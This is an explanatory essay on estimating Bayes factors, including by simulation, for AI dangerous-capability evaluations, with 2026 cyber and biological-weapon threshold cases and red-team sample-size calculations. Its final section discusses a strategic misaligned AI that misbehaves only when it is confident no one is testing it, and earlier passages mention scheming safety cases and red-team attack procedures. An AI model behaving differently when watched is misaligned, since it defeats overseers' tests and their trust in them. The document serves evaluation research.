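# Simulation-based Bayes factors for dangerous-capability evaluations

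## What it means for an evaluation result to favour one hypothesis

A Bayes factor measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Often a formula gives both probabilities. When there is no usable formula, a statistician can write a program that simulates the process that produced the data, run it many times under each hypothesis, and estimate the Bayes factor from the simulated results. Population geneticists and particle physicists, among others, use this approach. It might also help AI safety researchers judge how strongly a test score supports the claim that an AI model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability.

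### Evaluations, thresholds and scores

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and they also bring in outside evaluators, who often have only black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines this as being able to query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but not to examine anything inside it. The evaluators end up with a set of scores, such as the number of tasks solved, steps completed or harmful answers obtained. Charnock and colleagues worry about false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability, and false positives, where they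 overestimate what the model can do.

Evaluation scores matter because companies use them to make decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling severe risks, defines a capability threshold as something a model might do, or help a person do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because nobody can test this directly, OpenAI runs automated tests on proxy tasks and sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. The final decision also rests on what OpenAI calls holistic judgment.

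A score can understate or overstate a model's capability. A model may score low because the evaluators did a poor job of elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools, attempts and training that bring out the most a model can do. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Evaluators also remove obstacles that would mask ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, switched off the cyber safeguards of three OpenAI models before testing them on a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns against reading the results as the performance of the public versions. A model may also score high on tasks whose solutions it saw in training.

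H1 is the hypothesis that a model has the capability at or above the threshold, and H0 is the hypothesis that it does not. How strongly a score favours H1 over H0 depends on how much more probable the score is under H1 than under H0.

### From a score to a Bayes factor

Write *x* for the observed result and *θ* for whatever a hypothesis leaves open, such as the model's chance of solving a task. The likelihood, *p*(*x* | *θ*, H), is the probability of the result given the hypothesis and one particular value of *θ*. "Above the threshold" does not fix *θ*, though. It allows a range of values, and the analyst has to say how plausible each one is. That weighting is the prior. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the marginal likelihood:

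$$p(x\mid H)=\int p(x\mid \theta,H)\,p(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, with H1 on top:

$$B(x)=\frac{p(x\mid H_1)}{p(x\mid H_0)}$$

A factor above 1 favours H1, and a factor below 1 favours H0.

For example, suppose an evaluator gives a model two independent attempts at one task. Under H1, the model is above the threshold and succeeds on either 60% or 90% of attempts, with half the prior weight on each rate. Under H0, it is below the threshold and succeeds on either 10% or 40%, also with equal weights. If both attempts succeed, the likelihoods under H1 are 0.36 and 0.81, which average to 0.585. Under H0 they are 0.01 and 0.16, which average to 0.085. The Bayes factor in favour of H1 is 0.585 / 0.085, or about 6.9.

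| Successes in two attempts | Probability under H1 | Probability under H0 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.585 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.085 | 6.88 |

One success out of two is no evidence at all here, because it is equally probable either way.

A Bayes factor is not yet a probability that the model is dangerous. For that one also needs the prior odds, P(H1) / P(H0), which express what the evaluator believed before seeing the result. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the result, and Bayes' rule connects them:

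$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{Bayes factor}\times\text{prior odds}$$

If an evaluator starts with a 10% belief in H1, the odds are 1 to 9. Seeing two successes would raise those odds to 6.88 / 9, or about 0.76, which is a probability of 43%.

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published only decades later, Turing (2015) called the rule the factor principle and illustrated it with a man who has died in his bed. He supposed that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two in three of those die in bed, against one in four of the men who die of something else. The factor is (2/3) / (1/4) = 8/3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this factor gives odds of 2 to 3 that the man died of heart failure.

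The rule is hard to apply to AI mostly because the denominator, the probability of the result under H0, is hard to estimate. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that a genuine ability will nearly always produce a convincing performance, so the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how often the same performance appears without the ability. They point out that a language model's correct answers can come from memorised material, shortcuts, or benchmark contamination, meaning test items that leaked into the training data. In the toy case, if a leaked solution gave models below the threshold the same 60% and 90% success rates as models above it, the two probability columns would be identical and every Bayes factor would be 1, so even two successes would favour neither hypothesis.

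The Bayes factor also depends on the prior within each hypothesis. For two successes, it rises to 9.5 if all of H1's weight is on the 90% rate and falls to 4.2 if all of it is on 60%. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) states that a Bayes factor is valid only for the prior used to compute it, and recommends other statistical methods where no defensible prior exists. This objection is a strong one for capability thresholds. OpenAI words its thresholds as things a model could do in the world, and somebody has to translate those words into a distribution of success rates before computing a Bayes factor.

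Reviewers have already tried to weigh evaluation results in roughly this way, by judgment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They asked how strongly the test outcomes supported each claim of inability. The two members who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". A simulation would at least make the assumptions behind such a weighing explicit, so that a critic could change one and rerun the simulation.

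### When the likelihood is out of reach

Current evaluations are rarely as simple as two attempts at one task, for which the likelihood can be written on one line. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a test on a simulated corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

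Consider what it would take to write down the probability that an attempt ends at step 22. The score is the end of a long series of events of which it keeps no trace: which machine the model probed first, whether it noticed a stray password, how long it spent in a dead end before trying something else, how much of its computing budget was left by step 20. A great many different histories end at 22. If *z* stands for one complete history, the likelihood is a sum over all of them:

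$$p(x\mid\theta,H)=\sum_z p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid\theta,H)$$

Even if each of the 32 steps could go only two ways, there would be about 4.3 billion histories, and real attempts branch at every command. Statisticians call a likelihood intractable when they cannot calculate it in practice for reasons like this.

Producing one history is much easier. A simulator draws a value of *θ* from the prior, samples the outcome of each step in order according to its probability, and outputs the final score, without listing the histories that did not occur. Dax and colleagues describe the same situation in particle physics, where programs simulate the particles a theory predicts and the detector readings those particles produce, without calculating the probability of the readings.

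A simple way to estimate a Bayes factor is to count how often simulations under each hypothesis reproduce the observed result, but this is practical only when there are few possible results. In the toy case, 100,000 simulated evaluations under each hypothesis would give about 58,500 double successes under H1 and 8,500 under H0, and the ratio is close to the exact 6.88. But ten attempts, each with a score from 0 to 32, can come out in about 1.5 quadrillion ways, so hardly any simulated evaluation will match the real one.

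Two families of methods get around this. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the full data with a few summary statistics, such as the average number of steps, and counts the simulations whose summaries are close to the observed ones. Classifier-based estimation trains a program, usually a neural network, to distinguish results simulated under H1 from those simulated under H0, then converts its output for the real result into a Bayes factor. Both methods give approximations, so we need a standard for judging their accuracy.

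### Calibration

Let *R* be the Bayes factor that some method reports. The method is calibrated if, for every value *K* that it can report,

$$P(R=K\mid H_1)=K\times P(R=K\mid H_0)$$

For methods that report a continuous range of values, the probabilities are probability densities. If we simulate equal numbers of evaluations under H1 and H0, a calibrated method assigns a factor of 5 to five times as many evaluations from H1 as from H0. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration by the same property, in logarithms. If we treat the reported log-ratio as new data and compute its own log-ratio, we get the same number.

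Exact Bayes factors always pass this check. By the definition of *B*, each result *x* with *B*(*x*) = *K* is *K* times as probable under H1 as under H0, so the total probability of all such results is also *K* times as large under H1.

Two facts follow for any calibrated method. The first concerns its average. **When H0 is true, the average reported Bayes factor for H1 is 1.** To get the average, multiply each value *K* by its probability under H0 and add up. By calibration, each product *K* × P(*R* = *K* | H0) equals P(*R* = *K* | H1), and those probabilities sum to 1. (If some results are possible under H1 and impossible under H0, the average is below 1.)

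When H0 is true, the Bayes factor for the false hypothesis still averages exactly 1, because a few large values offset the many small ones. In the table, the factor under H0 is 0.145 in 58.5% of evaluations, 1 in another 33%, and 6.88 in the remaining 8.5%. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing-Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (2026) calls this equality the Turing identity. Statisticians use it to look for errors in their software, although Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025) showed that such checks miss many faults that a fuller test of calibration detects.

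**When H0 is true, a calibrated method reports a factor of *K* or more with probability at most 1/*K***, because its factors average 1. If the probability were higher, these reports alone would contribute more than *K* × 1/*K* = 1 to the average, and the other reports could not lower it because no factor is negative. A calibrated method will therefore report a factor of 20 or more for dangerous capability in at most one in twenty evaluations, on average, of models that lack it.

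The same argument applies with the hypotheses swapped. When H1 is true, the probability of a Bayes factor of 1/20 or less is also at most one in twenty. This limits false reassurance, which is the worse mistake for a safety decision.

The limit holds on average over the prior, but not necessarily for each model in it. In the toy case, a model that fails both attempts gets a factor of 0.145, or 6.88 to 1 in favour of H0, so the limit on how often this should happen to capable models is 1/6.88, or 14.5%. It happens 8.5% of the time across H1 as a whole, but 16% of the time for a model with a 60% success rate, which exceeds the limit. The guarantee is weakest for models just above the threshold, which are the most likely to produce this misleading result. A method calibrated on simulated results also has no guarantee on real ones if the simulators describe the real process badly.

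### Discrimination

A method that reports a Bayes factor of 1 for every evaluation, whatever the score, is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it never favours either hypothesis. It reports 1 with probability 1 under both H1 and H0, so the ratio of those probabilities is also 1, as the definition of calibration requires. Noé and colleagues describe the same limit arising from the data. As the two hypotheses become impossible to separate, all the calibrated log-ratios shrink to zero, which is a Bayes factor of 1.

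Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose the evaluator in the toy case records only whether the model succeeded at least once. At least one success has probability 0.915 under H1 and 0.415 under H0, which gives a factor of 2.2. This is a correct and calibrated Bayes factor for the cruder record, but if the model succeeded twice, the full data would have given 6.88. In *B-B plot*, a paper on gravitational-wave astronomy, Barsode (2026) makes the general point that for any single number computed from the data, however arbitrary, the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses will pass the calibration test, even if it is far from the Bayes factor for the data themselves. Barsode adds that such a ratio can still be validly read as odds, though it is weaker evidence than the data could have supplied.

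A method also needs discrimination, the extent to which its reports differ between H1 and H0. One common measure is the average logarithm of the Bayes factor when H1 is true. With base-2 logarithms, this average is 1.39 bits for the full toy data, 0.81 bits for the cruder record, and 0 bits for the method that always reports a Bayes factor of 1.

How well a result distinguishes between hypotheses depends on the test as much as on the statistics. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers attack procedures that try to get harmful output from a model. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones yields strong evidence from a single trial. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, it yields none. Readers cannot tell from a published success rate of 90% which procedure the evaluators used.

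No published evaluation appears to have used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) or a trained classifier to judge whether an AI model is above a dangerous-capability threshold. To do so, these methods would need to produce Bayes factors that are calibrated on real models and still distinguish between the hypotheses when the evaluator has only black-box scores. The only evidence on whether they could comes from similar cases, namely work in other sciences where researchers could compare the methods with known answers, and AI evaluations simple enough to calculate exactly.

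## Two threshold judgments made from evaluation scores in 2026

Evaluators and developers now decide by argument rather than calculation whether a model's scores show that it has reached a capability threshold. In 2026, for example, AISI concluded that two OpenAI models' success on a simulated company network supported OpenAI's highest cyber rating. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known biological and chemical weapons, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

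### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI's framework has a level above "High", called "Critical", which a model reaches in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions. The zero-day condition is that the model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. The novel-attack condition is that the model can devise a new attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. H1 is the hypothesis that a model meets at least one of these conditions, and H0 is that it meets neither.

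AISI's evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a fictional research company. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest cyber range, meaning a practice network for attacks and defence. In the range that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April, the designers had left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no such route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

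| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

To judge whether the results met the threshold, AISI matched features of the test to the wording of the novel-attack condition. AISI had hardened the network with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and the models received only an objective. They then did what AISI called original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating.

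OpenAI already held that view of the older model. Kovacs (2026) reported the rating on 2 September in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, three months before AISI published. In a statement made before the model's release, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. That is a claim that the posterior probability of H1 is too high to ignore, whereas AISI's word "support" is a claim about the evidence and amounts to a Bayes factor above 1. Neither organisation put a number on its claim.

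### What twelve successes establish

The twelve runs leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve Zero Energy as AISI ran it. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would solve it twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about H1, because the threshold concerns hardened targets in general and Zero Energy is one target with some peculiarities.

Several features of the test made the task easier. Automated protections were running, but no security team watched the network or responded. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other caveats from AISI's technical report: one Windows protection was off, the software patches dated from before September 2026, and the goal was narrow.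 Each of these could let a model below the threshold succeed, which would raise the denominator of the Bayes factor.

Other features of the test could have held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The range also had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer entry points but a simpler network to navigate. Thesis9 reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". It is a floor for performance in this environment, but not for performance on a defended company network, where a model might be caught or might lack the head start. The results also do not describe the public versions of the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards.

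To compute a Bayes factor, an evaluator would need to know how many below-threshold models could solve this range anyway. Call that share *q*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these models succeed in 95% of runs, that other below-threshold models succeed in 10%, and that every model above the threshold succeeds in 95%. After *n* successes in *n* runs, the Bayes factor is

$$B=\frac{0.95^n}{q\times 0.95^n+(1-q)\times 0.10^n}$$

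As *n* grows, the last term vanishes and the factor approaches 1/*q*.

| Share of below-threshold models that can solve the range (*q*) | Bayes factor after 1 success | Bayes factor after 12 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

More runs help only up to a point, because they all use the same network and share the same set-up error. If half of all below-threshold models could solve Zero Energy, even a thousand successful runs would give a Bayes factor of only 2.

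AISI's results give some evidence about *q*. A reference model is one that evaluators know, from other evidence, to have or to lack the capability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, comes close to being one because OpenAI had rated it High and not Critical. If an evaluator starts out treating all values of *q* as equally plausible, the average *q* is 1/2, which gives the twelve successes a factor of 2. One below-threshold model that cannot solve the range lowers the average to 1/3 and raises the factor only to 3. After *m* such models the average is 1/(*m* + 2), so a factor of 20 would require 18 of them.

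GPT-5.6 Sol is also an imperfect reference. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. It may also have been far below the threshold, in which case its failure is weak evidence about models just below the threshold. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, and to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Both would help to estimate *q*.

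Two evaluators reported different results against targets they described as hardened, so the interpretation depends heavily on what "hardened" means. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but that these capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's tests, the same model defeated Zero Energy, a network AISI considered hardened, in every completed run. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were harder, but OpenAI's definition gives no scale for comparing them, and AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its April range. If Zero Energy falls short of what OpenAI means by hardened, *q* could be large. AISI's results favour H1 under any plausible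 *q*, so "support" is a fair word, but they do not establish whether that support is slight or strong.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 has safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5 is for approved users, with some of those safeguards lifted. In the accompanying system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic compared the model with two thresholds from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

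CB-1 concerns known weapons. Here H1 is the hypothesis that the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy biological or chemical weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. H0 is the hypothesis that it cannot. Anthropic gathered expert reviews and ran automated tests, for which it had set benchmarks of "notable" capability:

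| Automated test | Benchmark | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (experts' average) | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |

Mythos 5 met two of the four benchmarks, yet Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities. The company argued that the expert reviews were strong and that it had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier, generally weaker models. It would therefore classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". In Bayesian terms, the prior odds already favoured H1. If those odds were 9 to 1, the new results would need a Bayes factor below 1/9 to make H0 more probable than H1.

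The near miss on the first virology task, a score of 0.77, is probably only weak evidence against H1. Two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82, and Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn credit under the scoring guide. If a capable model can lose marks by being brief, then 0.77 is not much less probable under H1 than under H0. This explanation is sensible, but Anthropic arrived at it after seeing the score. A simulator would have to specify in advance how often a capable model loses marks for brevity.

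### The evidence for and against CB-2

CB-2 concerns new weapons. Under H1, Mythos 5 can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them, so a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Under H0, it cannot. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models.

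In one automated test, Mythos 5 had to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design better ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the US labour market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5's average score over eight attempts was above the 75th percentile of these people on design and above the 90th on prediction. One attempt scored higher than the best human on design.

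In another test, models predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Every tested model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward exceeded the benchmark, which was the performance of an existing protein model. Anthropic had judged its earlier models to be below CB-2. If those judgments were correct, models below the threshold routinely pass this benchmark, and passing it gives a Bayes factor close to 1.

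Anthropic described success on both tests as a "necessary but insufficient" sign of skill in biological design. "Necessary" means that a model with the skill will almost certainly pass, so the numerator of the Bayes factor is close to 1. Because success is "insufficient", some models without the skill will pass too, and the Bayes factor depends on what fraction of them do.

The virus-shell test gave a more informative result when the researchers supplied potentially misleading training data. The earlier models' scores fell while those of Mythos 5 held steady, and Anthropic listed this among its strongest evidence for CB-2. The result is good evidence that Mythos 5 has better scientific judgment than its predecessors. Whether it is evidence of CB-2 depends also on how a model above that threshold would score. No one has established that any model is above it, so the numerator of the Bayes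 factor for CB-2 has no reference model either.

Anthropic saw the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability in an exercise on protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models, and all six pairs had Mythos 5. After 16 hours, two of the generalist pairs had outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

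With six teams, luck could explain much of this. If Mythos 5 had removed the specialists' advantage completely, every ranking of the teams would be equally likely, and exactly two generalist teams would finish ahead of all the specialists 15% of the time. Suppose instead that the specialists kept an advantage, so that each specialist team was three times as likely as each generalist team to take first place, and then each later place among the teams remaining. The same outcome would occur 4.1% of the time:

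$$\frac{3}{12}\times\frac{2}{11}\times\frac{9}{10}\approx 0.041$$

The ratio is 3.7 assuming a threefold advantage, but that assumption is arbitrary. With a twofold advantage, the ratio would be 2.1. Either figure would measure the evidence that Mythos 5 cancels the advantage of specialist knowledge in one plant-biology exercise, which falls short of developing a weapon.

The argument that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold rested on experts' observations of its behavior. In another trial, five teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced a new approach. It tended to accept a user's framing, sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them, and gave optimistic estimates that it later had to retract. Anthropic said it could not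 test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work.

Anthropic gave impressive scores less weight because, in its experience, AI models do less well in real settings than on well-specified tasks. This implies that high scores are fairly common among models that lack the real-world capability, which would make the denominator of the Bayes factor fairly large. Anthropic did not say how common they are, so a reader cannot tell how much weight the scores lost. It also argued that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes considerable expertise, both in the science and in using language models. That is a good reason to doubt that most users would reach the tested level. The argument is weaker for CB-2, which concerns a well-resourced team that could presumably hire people with those skills.

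Some of the trials had a control group. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. This comparison estimates how much Mythos 5 helps, but a model below the threshold might help chemists too. A Bayes factor needs a comparison between people using a model above the threshold and people using one below it.

The wording of H1 also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It also records that Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an updated threshold. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That finding would bear directly on H1 under the earlier wording, but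 it is compatible with H0 under the new one. A Bayes factor for "CB-2" therefore can't be interpreted unless the evaluator specifies which wording it refers to.

Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about newer models. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". It assessed Claude Opus 5 by comparison, judging that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Graders estimated that reproducing that model's submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with an average of 72.5 for the rice exercise with the older Mythos 5. The tasks were different, so a trigger such as "30 working days saved" would mean little unless the developer also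 specified the task.

### The case for acting without a number

A developer may not need to know how strong its evidence is to decide whether to use safeguards. Suppose that leaving safeguards off a model above the threshold would do 100 times as much harm as putting needless safeguards on a model below it. Using safeguards then minimizes expected harm whenever the odds of H1 exceed 1 to 100. With prior odds of 1 to 9, only a Bayes factor below 0.09 would justify leaving them off. The developer would use safeguards whether the factor was 0.5, 3 or 20, so an evaluator could reasonably spend the time improving the safeguards instead of the estimate.

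Both companies acted in roughly this way. OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out a capability. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but still restricted access to its advanced biology capabilities. It sent blocked requests from Fable 5's users to an older model. Anthropic says in the system card that whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less load-bearing" once the necessary protections are in place.

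Experts can also use evidence that no benchmark in the table records, such as seeing a model notice a flaw in a plan and then carry out the plan anyway. Their judgment becomes more important as tests stop distinguishing between models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether its models could automate research. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. However, there are too few settled cases to measure the error rate of such judgments. Experts who say "below the threshold" may be right nearly always or only somewhat more often than not.

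Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model sooner, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests. In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The strength of evidence matters most in decisions like this, when a developer wants to relax a protection and needs to know how confidently it can favour H0.

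### Thresholds closer to the tests

With a threshold like CB-2, "not crossed" is easier to defend than "crossed". Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a team build and release a new weapon, so evidence for H1 is always indirect, while a single missing or doubtful step can seem enough to accept H0. In a Bayes factor, however, a doubtful step would count against H1 only to the extent that such doubt is more likely when the model is below the threshold. If evaluators would be equally unsure either way because they cannot test the step, their doubt would not count at all.

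Developers could also add warning levels below the final threshold and commit to them in advance. A level might depend on how quickly a team with the model completes a harmless substitute for one difficult step, or on how often an expert has to correct the model. H1 would then describe something that evaluators can measure. But crossing a warning level gives less information about the catastrophe that the final threshold is meant to prevent, and someone still has to decide what each level should trigger.

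A cyber threshold could likewise be set as a probability, such as at least a 50% chance of taking over a network drawn at random from a described class, against active defenders and within a fixed budget. H1 would cover chances from 50% to 100%, and H0 chances below 50%. If all values within each range are equally plausible, taking over *k* out of *k* different networks gives a Bayes factor of 2<sup>*k*+1</sup> − 1. One network gives 3, three give 15 and five give 63. Twelve runs on a single network still count as one network, however reliably the model succeeds on it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, so testing on many networks of that quality would take a lot of work.

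## A red-team run with no harmful outputs: the exact calculation

Some evaluations are simple enough for an evaluator to calculate the Bayes factor exactly, without simulation. One example is a red-team run in which testers attack a model with prompts designed to draw out harmful output, and every attack fails. Developers often cite such a run as evidence of safety. It can be very strong evidence or almost none, depending on how often the same attacks would succeed against a dangerous model and against a safe one.

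### The Bayes factor for a clean run

Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that one trial produces a harmful output if H1 is true, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the probability if H0 is true. If the trials are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> under H1 and (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> under H0, so the Bayes factor is

$$B=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

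Kaur applies this formula to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts, taking H1 to be an elevated rate of harmful output and H0 to be half that rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no harmful outputs gives a Bayes factor of 0.77, which favours H0 by only 1.3 to 1. The evidence is weak because such a run is likely under both hypotheses, with a probability of 59% even at the higher rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the factor is 0.073, which favours H0 by nearly 14 to 1. A model with the higher rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average, so finding none is stronger evidence for H0.

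With rates of 1% under H1 and 0.5% under H0, even a run with one harmful output favours H0, by 6.8 to 1, because one is closer to the two or three expected under H0 than to the five expected under H1. This is the right answer when comparing rates, but it changes if the question is whether the model can produce the output at all. One reproduced example is then strong evidence that it can. A run with no harmful outputs is weak evidence that it cannot, unless the testers would probably have elicited the output from a model capable of producing it.

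The number of trials needed grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer. The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds towards H0 by a given factor when the harm rate under H0 is half the rate under H1.

| Rate under H1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
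| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A developer who starts from even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the number of prompts in the last column. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough at a rate of 1% but far too few at lower rates.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean run cannot double the odds of H0 if H1's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Better statistics cannot raise the ceiling because, by the data processing inequality, no way of rescoring or combining results can add information about which hypothesis is true. This holds for ABC and trained classifiers as well as for calculations by hand.

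### Why the gap matters more than attack success

The rates *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> depend on the whole test, not only on the model. A more skilful attacker or a stricter scoring rule changes both. The strength of the evidence depends on how far apart they are.

If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, as in the earlier example, one failed campaign favours H0 by 9 to 1. At the rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to match that. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, even five failures in a row favour H0 by only 7.6 to 1, which is weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case.

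Evaluators also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A new trial starts over with a different operator or random seed. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence.

Testers need reference models to estimate *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub>. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models with a known capability but almost never report how often their own attacks succeed on them. The rate for safe models, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is harder to measure. If testers can only put an upper limit on it, they can use that limit in the formula, which is cautious because it understates the evidence for H0.

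A reference model is a poor guide to a model that recognises the test and holds back. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a simple safety argument of this kind. Suppose a misaligned AI would misbehave on 1% of inputs, independently each time, and an aligned one never would. Starting from even odds, a thousand clean tests reduce the odds of misalignment to about 1 in 23,000. The paper then criticises the argument's assumption that the AI follows a fixed, non-strategic policy. If a misaligned AI misbehaves only when it is confident nobody is testing it, its rate of misbehaviour during tests is zero, so the Bayes factor stays at 1 however many tests it passes.

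### Prompts that resemble one another

The formula also assumes that the results for different prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of prompts reworded from the same template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 20 refusals within a family provide less evidence than 20 refusals of unrelated prompts.

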